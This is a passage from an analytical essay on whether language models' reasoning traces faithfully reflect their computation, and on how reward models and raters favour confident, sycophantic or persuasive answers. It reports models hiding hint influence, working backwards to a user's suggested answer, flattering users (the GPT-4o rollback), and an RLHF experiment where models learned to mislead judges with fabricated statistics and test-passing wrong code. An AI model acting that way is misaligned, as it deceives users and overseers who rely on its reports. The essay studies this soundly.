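Claude gave its account of the sum after it answered. Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, so the trace can be, and sometimes is, part of the process it describes. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, and the model got 8 for that step regardless of the answer the user had suggested.

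In a harder problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The graph showed that Claude worked backwards from this hint, dividing 4 by 5 and writing that the cosine was 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.755, which makes the correct answer about 3.78. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to reach the new one.

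Circuit tracing is too laborious to repeat over thousands of questions, so most researchers plant a hint and see whether the trace mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They showed that features such as a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing anywhere in its reasoning. The current version of the test works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
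2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a tag that looks like an answer key.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted one, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led a model to exploit hints more, the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

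Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Across 10,276 changed answers, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted the rate, and the kind of hint mattered more. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

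These figures look much better than Chen and colleagues', partly because the tests differed. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) used another version of the test on 11 models in December 2025. DeepSeek-R1 appears in all three studies, and its score depends heavily on who scored it and what they counted.

| Study | What counted | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The trace acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | 39% |
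| Young, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | The same, with more explicit hints, and the trace has to rely on the hint | 74.8% |
| Young, keyword search with three other models judging unclear cases | A telltale phrase is enough | 94.8% |
| Mehta | The response mentions the hint, whether or not the hint changed the answer | 32.3% |

The keyword search probably gives such high scores because a trace can mention the professor without indicating that the professor's opinion determined the answer. Mehta's low scores have the opposite problem. Responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials across all 11 models, and in 2% for GPT-5.2, but the hint must have had no effect in many of those trials, and a trace isn't less faithful for leaving out something irrelevant.

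Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies were yes. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them. That goes further than the evidence, because the hint was still in the conversation and the follow-up question told the model what to look for. Another of Mehta's experiments shows that such a prompt can strongly affect what models report. Models instructed to check for hints before answering reported a hint in every question of the main experiment, and in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

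Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that a short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. When they replaced each trace that had failed the test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in some settings and in 60% in one, so those traces had influenced some of the answers. They also sampled many traces for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from a small Google model mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Extra samples made little difference when the hints were tags.

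The objection is fair as a point about what "unfaithful" means, but it does little to help a reader, who normally sees one trace rather than sixteen. An omission also matters more when it concerns the thing that changed the answer. The three-dots test shows that a trace affected the answer, but a trace can do that and still describe the reasons wrongly. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out a problem with all tests of this kind, which is that language models can change their answers because of a stray comma or for no visible reason, so a change after a hint isn't always due to what the hint said.

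People who read only the final answer see even less. In a keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. The traces may also be getting less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported that the reasoning of some of their newest models is harder to monitor.

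### Sarkar's argument and the replies to it

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, proposes calling what a model writes about its own output an "exoplanation" instead of an "explanation", because the text comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe (*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, 2024). When a user asks a model for the reasons behind an output, the model runs again and predicts tokens, as it did the first time. A true explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or its internal activity. Sarkar argues that if the model can't access these when it writes the reply, it is "theoretically impossible" for the reply to reflect them, even if the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt.

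Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. The reply came from the same source as the made-up cases, though it looked like verification.

The addition case supports Sarkar's conclusion, but the argument for it has a weak premise. When a model writes a new token, it can draw on internal activity from earlier in the conversation as well as on the words. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, Claude already had features active for "rabbit" as a possible rhyme, and it used them to compose the second line. So a model can carry some information about its own earlier processing forward. It may not use that information when someone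 asks for an explanation, and in the case of 36 + 59 it evidently didn't. This is good evidence that models do not explain their own processing, but it doesn't show that they cannot.

Experiments on introspection also suggest that models' reports about themselves are unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude that makes it say by default that it can't answer, and that familiar names switch off. The circuit gives the model some indication of what it knows, but an unreliable one. By activating the features for a known answer, they got Claude to assert that an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays chess, and similar errors happen without any interference. In later work, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about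 one time in five, which is evidence of some introspection but far too low a rate for anyone to rely on what the model reports.

Another reply is that people are no better at explaining themselves. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen the face in that photograph.

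These experiments show that a fluent and sincere account of one's own reasons can be wrong, and that people accept such accounts from each other all the time. But the experiments don't make the model's account more accurate. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), which is about using models to explain human choices, treats human confabulation as a warning that applies to models too. The comparison with people also makes the model look better than it should here, because someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper does write down a small 1 and can report doing so.

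Sarkar grants that human explanations are useful even though they seldom describe mechanisms in the brain. Users mostly want to know whether an answer is right and what to do if it isn't. Sarkar argues that a model's justification can help with that, provided the software makes clear that the justification is not an account of how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating such texts as arguments for people to evaluate.

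### True of the numbers, false of the model

Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 is a sound argument, and a pupil could learn addition correctly from it. Six and nine make fifteen, three tens and five tens and the carried ten make nine tens, and the total is 95. The explanation is false only because the word "I" presents this calculation as the one Claude performed.

A faithful account of how the model added would have been a worse argument for its answer. "The sum is somewhere near 92 and ends in 5, so it is 95" works only if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, and a reader couldn't know whether it was. The textbook method persuades because each step is easy to check, and here each step is correct. So when an explanation is about something other than the model, such as arithmetic, unfaithfulness alone is no reason to reject it.

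Herrewijnen and colleagues are stricter, and hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is true when the action depends on how the model works, as it does when someone is predicting where the model will go wrong or whether a hint has swayed it. Someone who believed that Claude carries the one would expect it to make a pupil's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry and answering 85. When researchers interfered with its last-digit features, it answered 98 and 91, which are errors of a different kind.

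The cosine calculation was both unfaithful and unsound, but it looks much like the addition because both give a few short steps leading to a definite number. A reader can tell them apart by checking the steps, which is quick for 6 + 9 but requires a calculator for the cosine. An invalid step can be harder to see in longer problems.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's written steps are invalid even though its answer is correct. The test used artificial grade-school word problems, whose solutions a program can check step by step. The researchers trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, only on correct solutions with no unnecessary steps, to problems of up to 15 operations, and then gave it harder problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and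 31.6% at 23, or 750 of 2,376 correct answers.

The invalid steps appeared because the problems were harder than those the model had trained on, not because anyone had rewarded it for pleasing a reader or given it a bad example to imitate. Many of the traces still looked like proper solutions. On problems with 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces were well formed and had no arithmetic errors. Nearly all of these had a step that used the wrong quantity. One problem is to find how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given the numbers of manatees and of their glands and other organs. Each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that used the number of manatees in place of the number of glands would be adding animals to organs, but its arithmetic would be correct and it would still get the right number.

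The figures don't carry over to commercial models, which are thousands of times larger and have had much more varied training. It is also easy to get the right answer by chance, because every quantity in the problems is a whole number from 0 to 22 and an answer of zero is right about 15% of the time. The study tests whether the traces are valid, not whether they are faithful. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first part of every training solution, about a fifth of the text. The model learned to write the same sort of gibberish and answered as accurately as before, although none of its traces were valid.

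## What raters reward when they compare answers

Imitation was enough to make Claude misdescribe how it computed a sum. Preference training adds another pressure by rewarding the kind of answer raters choose. A rater's choice doesn't show why they made it, so a vote for the more accurate answer looks the same as a vote for the better-formatted one.

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues give the version for reward models:

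$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $r(A)$ is the score of answer A and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make

$$L = -\sum \ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

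as small as possible over all the pairs that people have compared. A pair adds 0.31 to this loss if the chosen answer scored one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Like the pretraining loss, it has no term for truth.

Suppose that raters choose a correct answer over an equally assertive wrong one 60% of the time, because the errors are hard to spot, and choose an assertive answer over an equally accurate hedged one 70% of the time. The scores are in log-odds, so correctness is worth ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and assertiveness is worth ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the two effects simply add up, a well-fitted reward model gives these scores:

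| | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0 |

The assertive wrong answer is 0.44 points ahead of the hedged correct one, so raters prefer it about 61% of the time.

An answer that is both assertive and correct still scores highest, so a model that can find the right answer gains by giving it. But a model that doesn't know the answer gains 0.85 points by sounding sure, whether or not its guess is right. After enough training on scores like these, the model would sound sure all the time, and readers couldn't use its tone to judge whether to believe it. If raters were better at spotting errors and chose the correct answer 85% of the time instead of 60%, the assertive wrong answer would beat the hedged correct one in only 29% of comparisons.

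### How raters miss errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that tone affects how well raters spot errors, an effect the example leaves out. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, marked which texts contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

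| Tone of the text | Texts in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the authoritative texts were the most accurate, when they were the least accurate. The cautious texts may have had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their error counts may be somewhat biased, but it would take a very large bias to produce this reversal. When other raters scored the texts overall, more assertive texts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. That doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores, since better texts may also sound more assertive.

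Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval at the expense of accuracy, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for agreement in data that Anthropic had used for preference training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more authoritative, then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choices from those features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

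Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the real effects were much smaller than those in the invented example. GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, so its mistakes affect the result.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a tougher test with 266 common misconceptions. In one, a user says that the sun looks yellow from space, and the sycophantic answer agrees, explaining that NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers like this above a bare correction, such as "that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that gave reasons above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions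 it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the reasoned correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

The 95% isn't surprising, because the bare correction gave readers no reason to believe it. The other comparison also favoured the false answers. Each was chosen from 4,096 attempts because a similar preference model scored it highest, while the corrections weren't selected this way. False answers without that selection would probably do worse. But the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain why some of them chose the false answers. They must have found those answers more convincing.

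### How reward models exaggerate small preferences

A reward model can have stronger biases than the people whose choices it learned from. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it while changing as little else as possible. The jargon version of a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure began "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

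Four reward models scored both versions, and three people judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. They disagreed least about lists, in about 15% of cases, because people liked lists too.

The reward models had probably picked up these biases from slight preferences in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

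Part of the exaggeration comes from how scores work. A reward model that learned the 54.4% figure perfectly would give jargon an extra 0.18 points. Of two otherwise equal answers, the one with jargon would always score higher, although people would choose it only slightly more often. Training pushes a model towards higher scores, so it can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does consistently.

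Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse, but this only reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

The more recent *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the well-known bias towards long answers has reversed in some reward models. It tested five models on school mathematics problems, using correct solutions of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. So a model trained today may well learn to be brief, but brevity doesn't make its answers any more likely to be right.

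Fein and colleagues found that reward models still penalized hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one that sounded sure.

The reward models also still favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model got right on its own, then added a user's suggestion of either the right answer or a wrong one. Treating the results as hits and false alarms gives a measure of sensitivity, $d'$, for each model.

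| Reward model | Agrees with a right suggestion | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% | 2.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 2.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% | 1.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% | 1.2 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 60.2% | 63.3% | −0.1 |

The top two models are about equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but AllenAI's agrees much more readily. The older model agreed with wrong suggestions slightly more often than with right ones. Each model was tested only on questions it could already answer, so the $d'$ values are too high for questions in general. The set of questions also differed for each model, so the values are only roughly comparable.

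Fein and colleagues fixed some of these biases without retraining the reward models. For hedging, they found the average difference between a model's internal activity on hedged answers and on direct ones, then subtracted that component before the model computed its score. The corrected models tended to favour a direct answer on questions they could judge correctly and a hedged one on questions they got wrong, which is consistent with honest hedging. The fix did not change their average accuracy on a general test.

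The same method failed to correct the bias toward agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. The study did not test whether chatbots trained with these reward models have the same biases.

### Raters also reward accuracy

These biases don't show that preference training makes models less accurate overall. Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. The chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what they wanted to hear. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too.

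The preference model could also judge truth better than its normal scores suggested. It chose less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues began the conversation it was scoring with a request for truthful answers. Without that request, it chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time when picking the best of 4,096 answers about the hardest misconceptions, all from a model instructed to be sycophantic. An ideal judge, which always chose a truthful answer if there was one, picked a sycophantic answer 25% of the time.

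Many people have found that preference training makes chatbots more helpful. Hosking and colleagues found that six of ten kinds of error lowered a text's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request, which raters can easily notice, lowered it most, while factual errors had much less effect. Higher ratings after preference training are therefore good evidence that answers have become more relevant and cooperative, but weaker evidence that they have become more accurate. The people who rate the finished model may miss the same errors as the people whose choices trained it.

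### Two products that people liked too much

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement by the company that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI changed several things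 at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the new reward contributed to the sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before the release also failed. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial had the same weakness as the thumbs-up reward, because both measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

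Public leaderboards can reward the same qualities. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a strength $\beta$ in place of a score for each answer. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe a correction that adds terms for style:

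$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z).$$

Here $z$ holds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is how much voters care about each. The difference in length is divided by the total length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. With these terms included, $\beta$ estimates how models would compare if their answers were equally long and similarly formatted. Length affected votes more than any of the formatting differences did. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

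In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it fell to fifth when Arena corrected for style, and that its answers in the votes Arena released were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released to the public, and Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The public version came 32nd.

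Correcting for length and formatting thus removed only three places of the thirty-place gap. Tone may account for some of the rest. When Arena later also corrected for emojis and emotional tone, the customised Llama dropped again, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. But the two Llama versions may also have differed in how useful their answers were, and The Decoder points out that score differences between models were often tiny, so a small change in score could move a model many places.

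Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang note that adjusting for length can also remove some real quality, because an answer that shows its working may be both longer and better. Their data came from ordinary votes, and only an experiment that varied style at random could separate the effect of style from that of quality.

Controlling for style has nevertheless become normal. Arena publishes four of its rankings with and without it, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as style. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site added a ranking for factual accuracy in July 2026 and later that month began ranking models with reward models built from its users' votes. Unless Arena corrects those reward models for style, they could reintroduce the voters' biases.

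### Are AI judges harder to fool?

In early studies, language models used as judges were still easily impressed, although they know more facts than most crowdworkers and don't get tired. The three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had bad grammar. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities helped AI judges but did not significantly help crowdworkers.

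In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues tested how explanations affect AI judges. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Sometimes they also included an explanation supporting the answer.

Without explanations, the judges accepted an average of 76.7% of the correct answers and 57.6% of the wrong ones. A plain explanation raised these figures to 87.4% and 70.3%. The judges became more willing to accept answers, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by average $d'$, did not clearly change. The confident style in the earlier invented example had the same effect. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed most of the problem.

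Cai and colleagues also wrote explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, and on average these worked no better than plain ones. But judges were slightly less willing to accept an answer when the text with it had only the form of an explanation and no content, and much less willing when the explanation came from a different question. They evidently noticed whether an explanation supported the answer, but often missed mismatches with the image.

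The effect was strongest in the eight open models, all fairly small, which on average rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw explanations. Four of the six commercial models rejected them 4–13 points less often. The other two rejected them more often, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2–6 points and GPT-5.6 Luna by 6–11 points. Luna also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but on a second set of questions it too accepted wrong answers more often. Developers therefore can't assume that a particular judge is free of this weakness.

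Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, did a similar test with text alone. Judges saw either an answer by itself or the answer with the reasoning trace that had led to it. Tu and colleagues conclude that weak judges are easily misled by fluent reasoning, while strong ones can sometimes use it to find mistakes. In one set of 500 factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Their published figures for that set give these rates:

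| Judge | Correct answers accepted, without and with the trace | Wrong answers accepted, without and with the trace | $d'$, without and with the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted nearly everything once it saw the reasoning. The two strong judges rejected many more wrong answers, but also many more correct ones. Their accuracy rose mainly because most of the answers were wrong, which favors a judge that rejects more. On these questions, the reasoning seems to have made the strong judges more likely to reject an answer but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their $d'$ fell slightly, but with only 116 correct answers in the set, the drops may be due to chance.

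The reverse happened on easy mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B judged 75.2% of the answers correctly without traces and 94.6% with them. Accepting more answers could explain nearly all of this improvement, since the model accepted 99% of them when it saw the traces and would have scored 94% by accepting every one.

Tu and colleagues also inserted irrelevant facts into the traces. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer when these facts were true, and more likely still when they were false. So judges respond to errors in the reasoning, but they also penalize correct answers for clumsy traces. Most of these tests used traces from Qwen3-8B, a small model. When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which writes better traces, even the strong judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

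## A reward model that could not see the story

Preference training could make a model better at convincing people without making it right more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment in which this seemed to happen. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, people accepted many more of a model's wrong answers, although the model had become no better at its tasks. Researchers who later examined the code found that the reward model never received the stories its questions were about, and that the model being trained received only their openings. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary preference training than it first appeared, but it clearly shows what happens when a judge must assess an answer by its text alone.

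### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was reading comprehension, using questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. A small open model, Llama 2 7B, had to pick one and argue for it.

In the second task, another small model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs for problems from a benchmark called APPS, which has about 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

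Both models first learned to imitate example answers and then trained on a reward. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had noticed in a pilot study that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

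People then judged answers from before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

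| Reward used in training | Wrong answers that judges accepted | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Change in share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of people's verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

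The paper's two headline figures, rises of 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for programming, come from the first column of results, which covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

For the Arena-based reward model, Wen and colleagues also give the change in correctness, a fall of 1.8 points. That is enough to work out where the extra acceptances came from. Let $a$ be the change in the share of answers that were correct and accepted, $b$ the change in those that were wrong and accepted, and $c$ the change in those that were correct and rejected. Then

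$$a + b = 9.4, \qquad b + c = 7.4, \qquad a + c = -1.8,$$

which gives $a = 0.1$, $b = 9.3$ and $c = -1.9$. Nearly all the additional answers that people accepted were wrong. Unlike the confident style in the earlier invented example, this training raised the false alarms almost alone, so the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The judges seem to have tried at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the reward, made more errors after training, so the decline wasn't due to a few gullible people.

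Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for being correct, using the answer key for reading and all the tests for programming. The models were correct more often, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. On the reading task, where the reward depended on the choice of answer but not on the argument for it, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure.

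### How the answers changed

On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments defended one answer throughout, the evidence appeared to support it, and the fallacies were harder to spot. Training had removed some of the contradictions that might have warned a reader who couldn't check the facts. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even judges who looked them up.

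One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both before and after training, the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. Before training, it argued loosely about attracting more authors. After training, it presented made-up statistics as quotations, with named economists and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A judge commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". But the statistics are about national economies, not publishers' income, so they would not support the answer even if they were real.

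Training also changed the incorrect programs. Before training, they typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of a judge's tests. In one case, the later program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on their own tests. And they contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can sell a 25-rouble ticket to everyone in a queue. The earlier program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and the judges noticed. The later program was also wrong, but it had no obvious mistake like that and passed five tests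 that a judge wrote.

### What was missing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the reading experiment with the Arena-based reward model, using the original code. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published model from before reinforcement learning answered B 88.5% of the time.

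Chandna and colleagues traced this to a setting that cut the stories off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They then used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions. For 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, they did not.

This left the model very little room to improve. If it answered correctly whenever the shortened story settled the question and guessed between the two answers otherwise, it would be right on about 55–56% of the training questions (11% + 44%). The lack of improvement in accuracy is therefore much less surprising than it looked.

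Both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they couldn't check quotations against it. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without mentioning the story. But it also leaves the story out of the list for the model in training, which did see the opening, so few readers would have noticed that the reward models weren't given any of it.

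Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the whole story available to both models. Llama 2 can't take in texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also revised the prompts so that the model had to reason before answering, and the reward model was told how to distinguish quotations that matched the story word for word from ones that did not. Finally, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story again.

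| Base model and prompts | Access to the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Opening only for the model, nothing for the reward model | About 52% → 50%, while the reward rose |
| New | Full story for both | 49% → about 70%, while the reward rose |
| New | Opening only for the model, nothing for the reward model | Stayed near 50%, without the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy |

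The second and third rows differ only in access to the story, so the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The first and third rows have the same restrictions, but only the first shows the original pattern, so something about the older model or its prompts must also have contributed. Chandna and colleagues did not test which. Their summary attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

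The difference between those two rows is also easy to overestimate. Accuracy in the original run fell by only about two points, and it was close to guessing both before and after. Chandna and colleagues count a rising reward as a failure only if accuracy falls, but a reward that rises while accuracy stays at 50% would be just as useless as a guide to truth.

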